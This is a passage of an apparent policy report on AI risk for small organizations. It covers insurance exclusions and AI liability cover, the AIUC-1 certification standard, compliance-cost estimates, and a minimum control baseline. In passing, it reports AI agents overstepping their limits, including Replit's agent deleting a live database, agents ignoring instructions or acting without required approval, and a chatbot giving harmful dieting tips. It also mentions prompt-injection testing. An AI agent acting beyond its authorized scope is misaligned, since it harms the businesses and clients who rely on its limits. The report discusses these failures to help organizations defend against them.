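American insurers generally have to file new wording with state regulators before using it in ordinary policies. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, and 3,955 concerned types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly carry. Every state except Minnesota had at least one.

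Trades Coverage sells insurance, so it has an interest in making customers worry about gaps. Its figures are also easy to misread. An insurer that files one form in 40 states probably adds 40 records to the total. A record "in force" means the insurer may use the form, but a given customer's policy may not contain it.

An insurer may save a filed form for riskier customers, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. Ropes & Gray reports that several insurers have said publicly that they have no current plans to use the exclusions they filed. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt ISO's exclusions immediately. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write those exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them.

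A separate analysis by Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, suggests that the exclusions are concentrated in certain types of policy and among a few insurers. Big “I” reports that about 40% of the filings were for umbrella and excess policies, which add cover above a main policy's limit and many very small firms don't buy. Seven insurers made more than 60% of the filings. Regulators had rejected fewer than 1% of them, so regulators are unlikely to stop the exclusions from spreading.

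At each renewal, the owner can check the policy's list of attached forms for the three ISO numbers. Some insurers write their own clauses, so the owner can also search the whole document for "artificial intelligence". If the broker confirms by email whether the policy contains an AI exclusion, the owner has dated evidence.

### Affirmative cover for small firms

Affirmative cover is insurance that expressly pays for losses caused by AI. Three American products suit small deployers, but they cover very different things.

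| Product | How a firm buys it | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| HSB AI Liability Insurance | As part of a business policy from an insurer that partners with HSB | Other people's claims for injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury |
| Cowbell AI Liability Insurance | As a separate policy through wholesale brokers, from 1 January 2027 | The firm's own losses and other people's claims after an "AI Incident" |
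| Testudo | As a separate policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London | Other people's claims over financial loss, defamation, copyright, injury, property damage or data disclosure |

In March 2026, HSB, part of the reinsurance group Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance that covers roughly what CG 40 47 removes. In one of HSB's examples, a shop employee uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, and the resulting leak damages a customer's home. The insurance would not cover a mistaken payment or a stolen API key. Partner insurers can approve limits of up to $100,000 themselves, as Jones reports in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*. Many general liability policies provide far more, at $1 million per incident.

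Cowbell's policy is much closer to what the bookkeeping firm needs. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists the events that count as an AI Incident, including an AI tool exceeding its authorized scope, acting without required approval, exposing data, producing inaccurate output or discriminating unlawfully. The policy may pay to investigate the incident, correct the output and replace money that the firm cannot recover. It may also pay usage charges run up by a looping agent or by someone with a stolen key.

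In principle, that covers all five failure classes, but a firm that never wrote down its agent's limits could struggle to show that the agent exceeded them. The two pages that set out what the agent may do and which payments need approval could therefore be as useful for supporting a claim as for preventing a loss.

Testudo designed its cover for businesses that use other companies' models, such as those behind customer service chatbots, so the cover might suit the online shop. It planned to sell the cover without lengthy audits. Armilla, another specialist that arranges cover through Lloyd's, insures AI vendors and their customers against false output and model drift, a gradual change in how well a model performs (Lloyd's, *Armilla AI*). A newer company, Harbor, raised $10 million to monitor customers' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to *AI exclusions are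 spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026).

HSB's announcement gives no price, and Insurance Journal reports neither a price nor a maximum payout for Cowbell's policy, so an owner who wants to compare prices has to ask a broker for quotes.

### Whether contractors have a replacement

The Trades Coverage report found no standalone policy from an admitted insurer that replaces the excluded cover for contractors. An admitted insurer is licensed by the state and files its policy wording there. If it fails, a state fund normally pays at least part of its customers' claims. A non-admitted insurer has more freedom over wording and price, but its customers usually lack that protection.

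The finding is consistent with the products above. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Cowbell sells its policy on a non-admitted basis. Cowbell had not yet announced the policy when Trades Coverage made its count. HSB's cover goes through regulators, but it is added to another insurer's policy rather than sold on its own. It does replace some of the coverage, so the subheading on Rosanes's article goes too far in stating that no admitted product does. A contractor can get HSB's cover only if its own insurer is a partner, and $100,000 may not be enough for a serious injury on a building site.

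### AIUC-1, a standard tied to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) works with suppliers of AI agents. It publishes a standard for agents called AIUC-1, arranges tests and audits against it, and offers insurance priced according to how safe an agent proves to be (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026 the standard had 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that outside testers must also attack a certified agent every quarter.

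Certification typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first compares the agent with the standard and helps the company fix any gaps. It then tests the agent for faults such as false output, prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an independent auditor examines the evidence. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes these steps and recommends the standard mainly for enterprises; Sigman works for Schellman, an audit firm. In Britain, the standards body BSI audits the operational controls.

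Stan reasonably considers insurance a stronger check than a voluntary code, because someone loses money if the controls fail. But AIUC also earns money from the standard's success, and other insurers back its policies, so the company that helps a customer pass may not bear most of the loss.

An eight-person bookkeeping firm would rarely have reason to certify its own agent. It could instead buy one from a certified supplier, but should check what the certificate covers. ElevenLabs, whose voice agents went through 5,835 tests, estimates that an agent built on its platform is "up to 75%" of the way to certification. The rest depends on the customer's set-up, so the supplier's certificate doesn't prove that the firm has set safe payment limits.

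Stan writes that customers who use a certified agent have insurance through Lloyd's, whereas Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* describes cover for losses of up to $50 million, which AI companies buy to protect their customers. The bookkeeping firm should ask its supplier whether the firm can claim directly, for which losses, and whether all the supplier's customers share one limit.

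Bookkeepers may soon hear more about the standard. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification in October 2026, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

### What underwriters ask

When the insurer Cowbell decides whether to insure a customer and at what price, it assesses the customer's AI under three headings. Observability concerns whether the firm knows which AI tools it runs and what they can reach, and whether someone can review, interrupt or reverse their actions. Autonomy, despite its name, mostly concerns reliability, including false output, bias, prompt injection and dependence on other companies. Governance concerns documents, testing, access controls and who is responsible for changes.

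These headings imply a set of requirements. The questions below are a plain-language version for a small firm, not Cowbell's application form.

| What the insurer wants to know | What the firm needs to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI tools do you use? | List them, including tools that staff chose themselves | A dated list |
| What can each one reach? | Remove unnecessary access | Screenshots of permissions |
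| What can it do without a person? | Set approval rules and limits outside the model | Bank or software settings |
| Can you stop it and reverse its actions? | Name someone to switch it off, and practise | A note of the last trial |
| How often is it wrong or unfair? | Test it on realistic cases | Questions, answers and results |
| Can an outsider manipulate it? | Get the supplier's attack tests and try a few injections | The supplier's report |
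| Which companies does it depend on? | Identify the vendor and ask for notice of changes | The supply contract |
| Who approves new uses and changes? | Make one person responsible | Dated approvals |
| What happens after an incident? | Write a one-page plan | The plan |

A small firm could meet most of these in a few days with its supplier's help. It would be much harder to measure bias reliably or to show Cowbell that the firm aligns with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI across an organization. The firm should answer "no" when that is true. The list leaves out duties whose breach rarely leads to an insured loss, such as telling customers that a chatbot is AI.

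Cowbell can also collect data continuously through software that connects to a customer's AI systems. This could reveal a risky change between renewals, but before allowing the connection, the charity should find out whether it would transmit any case notes.

Ropes & Gray reports that some insurers now make disclosure of AI use and governance a condition of cover. A wrong answer can therefore lead an insurer to reject a firm's whole claim, as well as affect the price of cover.

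### A claim paid and a claim refused

Suppose the bookkeeping firm is in the United States and buys a policy like Cowbell's with a $2,500 deductible. The firm tells the insurer that a person approves every payment. The agent later misreads the approval status of several invoices and releases $30,000 in duplicate payments. Most recipients return the money, but one has gone into liquidation, and $12,000 is lost.

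The firm sends the insurer its approval settings, the agent's log and the bank's record of the payments. Because the agent acted without a required approval, the event fits the trigger. The insurer pays $9,500 and may also pay for the investigation.

Now suppose the owner had switched off the approval step before applying, to save time, but still told the insurer that a person approved every payment. If the insurer discovered this in the log, it could refuse the claim because of the false answer and might cancel the policy. The firm also could not argue that the agent had skipped a required approval, because no approval was required.

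Even a careful firm could get the same refusal if it had only ordinary insurance. Its cyber insurer might refuse because nobody had broken into its systems, and its professional liability insurer might cite an absolute AI exclusion.

A further difficulty is that the money in this example belongs to the firm's clients. Cowbell's published list of liability claims includes discrimination, copyright and trademark infringement, injury and property damage, but not a client's purely financial loss. Yet in one of Bacudo's scenarios, clients sue a bookkeeping firm after its agent files tax returns with outdated rates. The list is not exhaustive, so the firm should ask the broker to confirm, citing the wording, that the policy covers both clients' money and clients' claims.

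### The United Kingdom and the European Union

ISO wrote its forms for American policies, so a British or European firm's policy is more likely to use the insurer's own wording. The policy may also have a sublimit, which is a lower maximum payout for one kind of loss. The website agentinsured-eu reports that Beazley and QBE limit AI-related payouts to about 10% of total cover in some cyber policies. The site is not an authoritative source, but the clause is worth looking for, since it would reduce £250,000 of cover to £25,000 for AI-related losses.

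Specialist cover is harder to find in Europe than in the United States. According to agentinsured-eu, Europe had no specialist AI insurer of its own in April 2026, and buyers relied on American insurers or the London market. Ropes & Gray finds that Lloyd's insurers often still decline risks from language models because they consider these risks too unpredictable to price. Lloyd's is a marketplace of many insurers, so some can refuse these risks while others back Testudo and Armilla. Lloyd's has a company in Brussels that can issue policies in the EU.

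Some countries do not allow insurance to pay regulatory fines, even under a broad policy. A firm facing an investigation under the EU's AI Act may still be able to insure its legal costs.

British law is more lenient than some about honest mistakes in an insurance application. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must give a fair presentation of its risks. If it carelessly omits its payment agent, and the insurer would have charged £1,000 instead of £500 had it known, the insurer may pay only half of a claim. The insurer can refuse the whole claim if it would never have insured the firm, or if the omission was deliberate or reckless. The simplest way to avoid a dispute over disclosure is to email the broker a short description of the agent before the policy starts and at each renewal.

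## What compliance costs a small organization

The testing and paperwork needed to describe an agent accurately to a broker can take days. Most of this work takes about as long in a small firm as in a large one. Suppose a firm spends 40 hours reading its vendor's terms, writing an incident plan and building a test set. At €50 an hour, that costs €2,000, which is €400 per employee in a firm of five and €4 in a firm of 500.

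The real gap is smaller than a hundredfold, because a firm of 500 probably runs several AI systems and must repeat some of the work for each. Training also costs more for a larger staff. But the amount of testing needed barely depends on size. A shop with 2,000 conversations a year needs as many tests as a bank with two million to be equally confident in its chatbot's failure rate.

### The EU's estimates

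The European Commission wants to cut the administrative burden on small and medium-sized firms by 35% by 2029, according to Pinsent Masons' *What the ‘AI Omnibus’ holds for businesses*. It will be hard to tell whether the AI Act contributes to that reduction. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal for the 2026 amendment, acknowledges that there are no reliable calculations of the Act's compliance costs.

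The Commission puts the cost of compliance at a theoretical maximum of about €10,000 for a company that provides a high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 in some cases to verify compliance. The trade association ACT cites Commission assessments that put the cost of one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. The figures may differ partly because the Commission assumes that the company already follows standard business procedures. A small firm that built its own agent to score job applicants might have no such procedures.

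The only cost estimate that applies to ordinary deployers is for AI literacy, which the Commission put at up to €1,000 a year per company, on top of training the company would provide anyway. The Commission started from a survey of 44 companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. About 36% of respondents put their extra yearly cost at up to €10,000, and 17% put it between €10,000 and €50,000. The Commission then chose a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented, so the €1,000 figure rests largely on its judgement.

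That guess also produces the largest item in the Commission's estimate of what the amendment would save businesses.

| Proposed change | Main assumption | Yearly saving | What the final law did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove companies' literacy duty | 222,750 companies save €1,000 each | €222.75 million | Softened the duty |
| Delay high-risk rules until technical standards are ready | Costs would be 34% higher without standards | €68–204 million | Set later fixed dates |
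| Simplify documents for mid-sized companies | 1,250 companies save €2,000 each | €2.5 million | Adopted the change |
| End registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies save 2.5 hours at €40 an hour | €148,500 | Simplified registration |

Including €3.7 million for public authorities, the expected savings total between €297 million and €433 million a year. Eunews (2025) linked these savings to lighter technical documentation, but documentation accounts for less than 1% of the total. An online shop that uses a chatbot it bought would benefit only from the change to the AI literacy duty. Companies still have that duty, so they will save less than the Commission calculated.

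The other inputs are weak too. The Commission assumed that 13.5% of companies with ten or more staff used AI. Eurostat found 20% for 2025, which would have put the literacy saving at €330 million. The 34% comes from the same small survey, and the Commission appears to have counted the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the 34% to about 57%.

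The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the savings estimates as simplistic and one-sided, and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings. The objection is fair, because training that a firm no longer provides counts as a saving in the table even if an untrained employee then pastes a client's file into the wrong service.

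### California's estimates and the UK's missing one

The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that, under its first draft rules, a company would need 120 hours to organise and record a risk assessment. At an average of $56.40 an hour for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, that comes to $6,768. Complying with the rules on automated decisions would take another 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time, or $21,874 to $32,810. Each later year would cost 15% to 30% as much as the first.

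These figures include only the cost of work that the new rules required beyond existing law. A company that had neglected its older duties would pay more.

The California Privacy Protection Agency later narrowed its rules on automated decisions to software that replaces, or largely replaces, human judgement in significant decisions. In its final statement of reasons, the agency expected these rules to affect 5,233 companies and cost them $448 million over ten years, or about $86,000 each.

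The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, compares firms by size. It covers the whole package of rules, including yearly cybersecurity audits, which account for most of the cost.

| | Small business | Typical business |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | $6,058–38,225 | $6,058–65,312 |
| Each later year | $16,377 | $20,431 |

The small business pays about 80% as much each year as the typical one. If the small business had 20 staff and the typical one 200, the yearly cost per employee would be $819 and $102 respectively. The similarity in total cost is partly an assumption, because the agency's original method gave firms of every size the same hours for risk assessments and automated decisions. Most small firms are exempt because they fall below the law's revenue and data thresholds.

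The UK government acknowledged in its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) that its AI security code would bring extra costs, but it published no estimate of them. Of the 65 organizations that answered a question about cost, 62% expected financial or other effects, but very few supplied data.

### What certificates, tests and insurance cost

Customers and insurers may ask a small firm for a certificate. The cheapest common one in Britain is Cyber Essentials, which is government-backed and covers basic computer security. IASME, which runs the scheme, lists the official fees in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each certifier sets its own price for the audited version, Cyber Essentials Plus, and Forensic Control (2026) publishes one. ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, gives prices for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard.

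| Purchase | Under 10 staff | 10 to 49 staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | £320 + VAT (€400) | £440 + VAT (€550) | IASME |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | £1,350 + VAT | £1,600 + VAT | Forensic Control |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | About £6,000 | Between £6,000 and £30,000 | ICAEW |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Individual quote | Individual quote | |
| Outside attack test of an AI system | Individual quote | Individual quote | |
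| AI liability insurance | Individual quote | Individual quote | |

The price of ISO/IEC 27001 is the closest guide to the cost of ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI. A price of £6,000 works out to £1,200 per employee in a firm of five, while even the top price of £30,000 works out to £120 per employee in a firm of 250.

Many of the other published estimates come from companies that sell help with compliance. Connection Technologies estimates that Cyber Essentials costs a firm of 25 people £1,800 to £3,500 in the first year, including preparation, security software and often a consultant. It also sells a managed service from £103 a month, or £1,236 a year, which looks cheap by comparison. The official fee doesn't cover preparation, but a firm that already has secure logins and up-to-date software may need to buy little else.

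Sellers can also get simple facts wrong. SureCloud gives indicative fees of £400 for small organizations and £500 for large ones, while IASME charges £440 and £600. An owner should check fees with the body that runs the scheme and ask any consultant for a breakdown that separates compulsory purchases from optional ones.

### What the GDPR did to small firms

The best evidence on how a broad digital law affects small firms comes from the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. A 2022 study by the economists Chen, Frey and Presidente compared companies in 61 countries and 34 industries by their exposure to the EU market. Profits fell by about 8% and sales by about 2% at companies that the law affected. The fall in profits was almost twice as large among small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

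Two other studies looked at markets instead of accounts. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with tools such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the GDPR led about a third to leave and halved the number of new ones.

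These effects are large, but the companies most affected were probably those that sell technology or depend on personal data. Such companies are much more like a small chatbot supplier than a bookkeeping firm, so strict AI rules might affect small deployers mainly by leaving them fewer suppliers. The GDPR also covers far more than any duty to test a chatbot would, and a fall in profits does not measure what people gained in privacy.

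### When a precaution pays for itself

Failures cost money too. The UK government believes that the impact of a successful attack outweighs the cost of good security. That may be true, but it compares a cost that a firm will certainly pay with a loss that it may never suffer. On money alone, a precaution is worthwhile if:

yearly cost < reduction in the yearly chance of a loss × size of the loss

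California's regulator estimated that its rules would bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, against costs of $4.8 billion. It expects businesses to avoid $111 billion of cybercrime losses in 2037 alone. Yet its 2024 assessment cites FBI figures in which victims across the United States reported losing $37.4 billion over the five years to 2023. Many victims never report a crime, and losses are rising, but the estimate is still hard to believe.

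The calculation is more useful for a single precaution. The online shop's expected yearly loss from a stolen key was $360, and a hard spending cap takes minutes to set, so the cap easily pays for itself. ISO/IEC 27001 certification, at £6,000, would take several years to pay for itself even if it prevented every loss in the shop's table, because those expected losses total only $1,560 a year.

It is less obvious that the bookkeeping firm's morning check of payments is worth its cost. At ten minutes a day for 250 working days, the check takes about 42 hours a year and costs €2,100. If the agent has a daily cap of €1,000 and the firm would otherwise compare its records only once a month, a fault could cost €30,000 before anyone noticed. The morning check would usually limit the loss to between €1,000 and €3,000, depending on weekends, so it pays for itself if it catches such a fault about once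 every 13 years.

Such calculations are a poor guide for the charity, which has to decide what it owes the people whose records it keeps. The law already sets some of those obligations.

### Budgets for the three organizations

The budgets below cover the work that the law, the vendors' rules and sensible testing would involve for each example organization. Each cell gives the hours for the first year, then for each later year. The hours and the rate of €50 an hour are all assumptions. The rate is higher than the Commission's €40 because the Commission started from 2020 labour costs.

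| Work | Charity of 12 | Shop of 20 | Bookkeeping firm of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, settings and data protection | 30, then 8 | 10, then 3 | 10, then 3 |
| Access, permissions and limits | 6, then 3 | 2, then 1 | 8, then 3 |
| Staff briefing | 15, then 7 | 7, then 3 | 10, then 5 |
| Testing | 4, then 2 | 28, then 16 | 15, then 11 |
| Regular checks | 12, then 12 | 35, then 35 | 42, then 42 |
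| Incident plan and practice | 4, then 2 | 4, then 2 | 6, then 2 |
| **Total hours** | **71, then 34** | **86, then 60** | **91, then 66** |
| **Cost of staff time** | **€3,550, then €1,700** | **€4,300, then €3,000** | **€4,550, then €3,300** |
| **Cost per head** | **€296, then €142** | **€215, then €150** | **€569, then €413** |

The charity's largest task is paperwork, mostly its data protection impact assessment. The staff briefing takes three hours to prepare and an hour for each of the 12 staff to attend. Those 15 hours cost €750, which is within the Commission's estimate of up to €1,000.

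At the shop, someone writes and runs the first set of 100 test questions, corrects the faults and repeats a shorter list each month. The largest cost is reading 20 conversations a week, at two minutes each. Reading 20 a month instead would take about 8 hours a year and save €1,350. But if 1% of conversations contain a bad answer, the chance of finding one within three months would fall from 93% to 45%. A shop with few complaints could reasonably start with weekly samples and switch to monthly ones after a quarter in which it finds no bad answers.

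The bookkeeping firm pays the most per head because it is the smallest and its agent handles money. Its morning check accounts for nearly two thirds of the hours in later years. If the firm already compares payments with invoices every day, the extra cost is close to zero. The budget leaves out the time spent approving payments, because someone had to approve them before the firm bought the agent.

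The totals exclude purchases. Cyber Essentials would add €550 a year for the charity or the shop and €400 for the bookkeeping firm, before tax. If the supplier has no recent attack tests to share, the firm might also pay for an outside test. Two days of testing at an assumed €1,000 a day would cost €2,000, nearly half the cost of all the firm's staff time in the first year. A supplier with 500 customers could commission the same test once for €4 per customer.

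## A minimum baseline assembled and tried on three organizations

A small deployer cannot work through every law, standard and checklist described so far in seventy to ninety hours in the first year, so it needs to know where these sources overlap and what they all miss. The table rates six of them against the five failure classes. The ratings are judgements, made for an ordinary deployer in the EU or the UK that uses a hosted model. "Required" means the source obliges the deployer to do something about that kind of failure, "advised" means it recommends a precaution or includes a question about one, and "absent" means it contains nothing specific.

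| Source | False or harmful statements | Disclosure of data | Mistaken or unauthorized actions | Runaway or stolen usage | Unfair or unreviewed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors' terms and guides | Required for high-risk advice, otherwise advised | Required | Required for high-stakes actions | Advised | Required |
| Law | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Required |
| EN 304 223 | Advised | Required | Required | Required for API access only | Absent |
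| Australian and New Zealand guide | Advised | Advised | Advised, in one general line | Absent | Advised |
| OWASP lists | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Absent |
| Insurers' questions | Advised | Advised | Advised | Absent | Advised |

Runaway usage is the worst-covered class. Three of the six sources don't cover it. Neither the law nor the vendors' terms require a spending cap, so recorded failures are the only reason for including one in the baseline.

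EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), binds only organizations that claim to follow it. It requires operators to identify ways of securing their APIs, which helps against stolen keys. For false statements, it mainly recommends that operators check their logs to see whether the model still produces the output they want. A bookkeeping firm that pays the wrong account would normally owe its client the money, but none of the laws described above requires the firm to limit its agent's payments beforehand.

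The insurers' row is based on Cowbell's questions, which are unusually detailed. According to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*, another American insurer, Philadelphia Indemnity, uses a form that asks what percentage of revenue comes from AI software or services and whether the business uses generative AI to produce original content. The bookkeeping firm could truthfully answer "none" and "no" while its agent released payments every day. British brokers told Sellers, in *Your client’s staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, that insurers have no consistent set of questions, so brokers volunteer whatever they judge important. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* suggests that customers ask their brokers, among other things, whether the controls an insurer expects will become binding. The bookkeeping firm should ask that in writing, because a yes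 would add requirements to its minimum.

### What the sources leave out

Small firms get the least help with agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guide does not discuss agents. The Cyber Readiness Institute, a non-profit that trains small firms in cyber security, mentions them once, in the introduction to its *Secure Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Small and Medium-sized Businesses* (2026). ETSI and OWASP give much better advice on permissions, but they wrote it for specialists, so the bookkeeping firm still has to decide for itself how much its agent may pay in one night.

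Harm to vulnerable users is a different kind of gap, because the sources contain many prohibitions but few instructions. The EU's AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest amendments, bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers systems that have this effect even if nobody intended it. OpenAI prohibits promoting unhealthy dieting to minors, and Anthropic prohibits promoting eating disorders to anyone. None of the six sources clearly requires a charity to work out who will use its chatbot and when a person should take over. ETSI recommends supporting people affected by a cyber security incident, but dangerous advice from a chatbot that was working normally would not count as one.

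When a deployer buys through a supplier, much of the guidance goes to the supplier instead of the deployer. Anthropic's *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API* warns customers that the company's safety features are "not failsafe" and describes committed partners as a second line of defence. When a shop buys a chatbot, that partner is the supplier, and the shop may never see the warning. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that a single system can create transparency duties for both provider and deployer, so the shop cannot assume that its supplier has met them all. ETSI requires an operator to investigate an outside provider but only recommends making sure that the provider follows the standard.

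An organization that hosts its own model loses most of the first row of the table, because no vendor monitors its requests or offers it a spending cap. The Australian guide covers only cloud services. ETSI treats an organization that adapts a model as a developer as well as an operator, which adds duties when the organization no longer has a vendor's help. A self-hosting organization should have to answer the questions it would otherwise ask a supplier, such as who installs security updates and who can log in to the server. If no employee or contractor can answer them, it should use a model hosted by a vendor.

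### Eight requirements for every small deployer

The core requirements below apply to every deployment, including a staff assistant that only drafts letters. The last column describes one way an organization could appear to meet each requirement without getting the benefit.

| Requirement | Why it is there | Evidence | Sham version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner and a deputy | Vendors' warnings and breach deadlines expire if nobody reads the messages | A dated page with both names and the address that receives notices | The name of a freelancer who has left |
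| A list of systems and what each can reach | Staff use unapproved tools, and thieves find forgotten keys and test projects | A dated list that includes free tools and plug-ins, made by asking staff | A list copied from the invoices |
| A data rule that someone has explained to staff | A temporary worker uploaded flood victims' details to ChatGPT, and EU law requires measures to support AI literacy | A page that names forbidden data and approved tools, with an attendance list | "Do not share sensitive data", with no approved tool |
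| Supplier terms checked | Data protection law requires a contract with any company that processes personal data for the deployer | The contract, with written answers on the model vendor, training, breaches and suspension | A security certificate for a different product |
| AI disclosed | The AI Act and Anthropic's terms require notices on most chatbots, and data protection law requires a privacy notice | A dated screenshot of the chat window or privacy notice | A clause in the terms and conditions |
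| Access and spending limits | Replit's agent deleted a live database, and stolen keys ran up large bills | Screenshots of permissions, two-step login and a hard cap | An instruction in the system prompt, or a budget that only sends alerts |
| A test before launch | Chatbots misstated an airline's refund terms and two doctors' qualifications | Questions, answers written beforehand, results, date and model version | The supplier's demonstration |
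| Logs and an incident plan | A bank may recall a payment only if someone phones quickly, and some data breaches have a 72-hour deadline | An exported log and a note of the last practice switch-off | A downloaded template with the blanks still in it |

Naming an owner doesn't directly prevent any failure, so it barely meets the test that each requirement should address a recorded failure or a legal duty. The baseline includes it because the other seven requirements soon lapse without it. As CSET observes, the owner in a small organization will already have another job. That person needs time set aside for this one.

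The core has no separate requirement for sensitive data because each organization can extend the data rule to suit the data it holds. The rule might be half a page for three architects, while for a charity that holds health information it includes the data protection impact assessment that the law almost certainly requires. Spending limits also vary. A staff assistant with a fixed monthly price needs no cap if the owner has switched off paid extras. If the supplier holds the vendor account, the deployer needs written confirmation that the supplier has set a cap and limits messages per visitor.

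The test has no universal pass mark either. A reasonable minimum is for the deployer to correct every wrong answer about money, safety or legal rights, then test the chatbot with new questions on the same subjects. If the deployer cannot correct such an answer, it should stop the chatbot from answering that kind of question.

The core requirements leave out several sensible precautions. An ISO certificate costs too much for most small deployers, and a separate policy on reporting security flaws adds little to an ordinary contact address. ETSI recommends independent security testing, but that is the supplier's job unless the deployer built the system. Insurance pays for harm after it happens, so buying it is a business decision rather than a condition of launching.

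### Additional requirements for riskier uses

A system has public contact if it sends text that no employee has read to people outside the organization. It has power to act if it can change something beyond its own conversation, such as a bank balance, a customer's record or somebody's inbox. It contributes to decisions about people if it scores, ranks or makes recommendations about individuals who could lose out as a result. A landlord's AI agent that shortlists tenants and emails the unsuccessful applicants meets all three definitions.

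| Use | Requirement | Why it is there | Evidence | Sham version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public contact | A rule for handing over to a person, covering children and people in distress | An eating-disorder charity's chatbot gave users weight-loss tips | Test conversations that reach a person | An inbox that nobody reads |
| Public contact | Regular reading of randomly chosen conversations | The supplier can change the model after the launch test | Dated notes that identify each conversation and any correction | "No issues" every week |
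| Power to act | A cap on total losses that other software enforces | Agents do not always follow instructions | The setting and a blocked test action | A limit in the system prompt |
| Power to act | A person's approval for any serious action that the organization cannot undo | Money paid to a thief may never come back | A record of who approved what, including refusals | One click for the whole queue |
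| Power to act | A regular check against a record that the agent did not write | People who approve many actions start to miss the bad ones | Initialled bank lists or change logs | The agent's own summary |
| Decisions about people | Review by a qualified person who can change the recommendation | OpenAI and Anthropic require human review in most such cases | Dated reviews, with changes and reasons | A manager who approves every ranking |
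| Decisions about people | Notice to the person and a way to object | Anthropic requires the notice, and data protection law often gives people a right to object | The notice and a record of objections | A sentence deep in the privacy policy |
| Decisions about people | A test with pairs of cases that differ only in age, name or a similar detail | Recruitment software allegedly rejected older applicants | The pairs and the results | The supplier's claim that its product is unbiased |

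Small payments can go out without approval if the total cap keeps them from adding up to a serious loss. The regular check should be daily for an agent that moves money, but weekly is often enough for one that books appointments.

The requirements for decisions about people go further than EU law until the postponed high-risk duties apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) dates those duties to 2027 and 2028. A baseline should include these requirements now because the vendors' terms and discrimination law already apply. An employer that meets them now will also have less to change later.

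### How other short lists differ

The Cyber Readiness Institute gives small firms 25 questions: ten for the firm itself, ten for its suppliers and five about cyber security. It also provides a sample policy with a form for employees to sign. The questions overlap with most of what the core covers on owners, inventories, data and suppliers. The two-step login requirement above comes from the cyber security questions. It is easy to add, and it matters because anyone who steals the password to an assistant account may be able to read months of saved conversations.

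It has no questions about spending limits, testing before launch or telling customers that a chatbot is AI, probably because the institute had in mind employees who type questions into ChatGPT. Its sample policy requires a person to review all output before use and forbids generative AI from making final decisions. That suits the charity quite well. The online shop would have to change the policy, because its chatbot replies to customers without a person reviewing each answer first.

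The institute also divides tools into "public" ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and "private" ones, and warns that anything entered into a public tool is accessible to everyone. That warning is too strong, because these vendors do not publish their customers' conversations. A worker who learned the rule by brand name might refuse a Copilot account covered by a proper contract but trust an unknown product because its vendor calls it private. The data rule should therefore name the approved account as well as the product.

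The institute's question about whether employees would know how to report a mistake and feel safe doing so is better than anything in the core as drafted. But the institute's own form makes reporting feel less safe, because employees must acknowledge that they may be fired for breaking the policy. Someone who has just pasted a client's file into the wrong service then has a good reason to say nothing while the 72 hours run out. The incident plan should promise that employees who promptly report an honest mistake will not be punished for it.

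CSET's short list starts at an earlier stage than the baseline, with whether the organization is ready for AI and has picked a suitable use. CSET cites early results in which 75% to 95% of generative AI projects missed their goals. The baseline omits these questions because a project can disappoint without causing harm, but they are worth an hour of the owner's time. For example, the owner might decide to use a searchable returns page, which can't invent a returns period as a language model can.

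CSET also recommends trial runs and launching in stages. Large companies can learn a lot this way, but a shop with 2,000 conversations a year has only about 40 a week, so showing the chatbot to one visitor in ten would produce four. The shop would learn more by launching to everyone in a week when the owner is in the office and reading every conversation, which few large companies could do. Reading 40 takes under an hour and a half.

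Hussain et al. propose a lean version of NIST's risk framework for small firms, with a catalogue of controls, an audit checklist and an incident drill. They report a 16% reduction in operational risk exposure, but measured it partly through pilot simulations, which cannot show that firms with such a list suffer fewer real failures. The baseline above has been tested even less, so the first organizations to use it should expect gaps or pointless items.

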